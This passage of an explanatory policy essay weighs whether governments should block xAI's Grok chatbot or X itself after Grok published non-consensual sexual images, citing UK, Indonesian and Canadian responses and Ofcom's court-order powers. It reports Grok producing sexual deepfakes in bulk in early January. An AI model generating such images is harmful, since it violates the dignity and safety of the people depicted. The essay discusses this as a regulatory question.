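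Blocking a general-purpose assistant prevents far more lawful use than unlawful use. People ask Grok to explain the news, write code and make ordinary pictures, and a block stops all of this because some users abuse one feature. Even in the spring study of Grok's replies on X, only about 3% of the conversations with images were confirmed cases of intimate images. A block on X itself would also cut off journalism and political debate that have nothing to do with Grok.

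British ministers considered banning X. On 9 January Prime Minister Keir Starmer said he wanted "all options" available, including a ban. Musk replied that the government wanted "any excuse for censorship", and US congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna called for sanctions if Britain went ahead. Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said the next day that his country was not considering a ban.

Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, or to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from it. Ofcom says it is unlikely to seek blocks routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression. The court must also find that an order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in Britain. These conditions make blocking slower but give the company a chance to contest a block before it takes effect.

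The governments that blocked Grok replied that the images themselves seriously violated people's rights. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes an attack on human rights, dignity and citizens' security online. The blocks were temporary, and people could still read and post on X.

That reply is fairly persuasive for the first weeks of January, when Grok was publishing sexual images in bulk and xAI had not yet shown that it could stop them. It weakens the longer a block lasts, especially if nobody tests whether the danger remains. Canada's recommendation to suspend only Grok Imagine would have left the rest of the chatbot available, but the commissioner could not enforce it. A regulator that could order such a suspension would have less reason to block the whole service.
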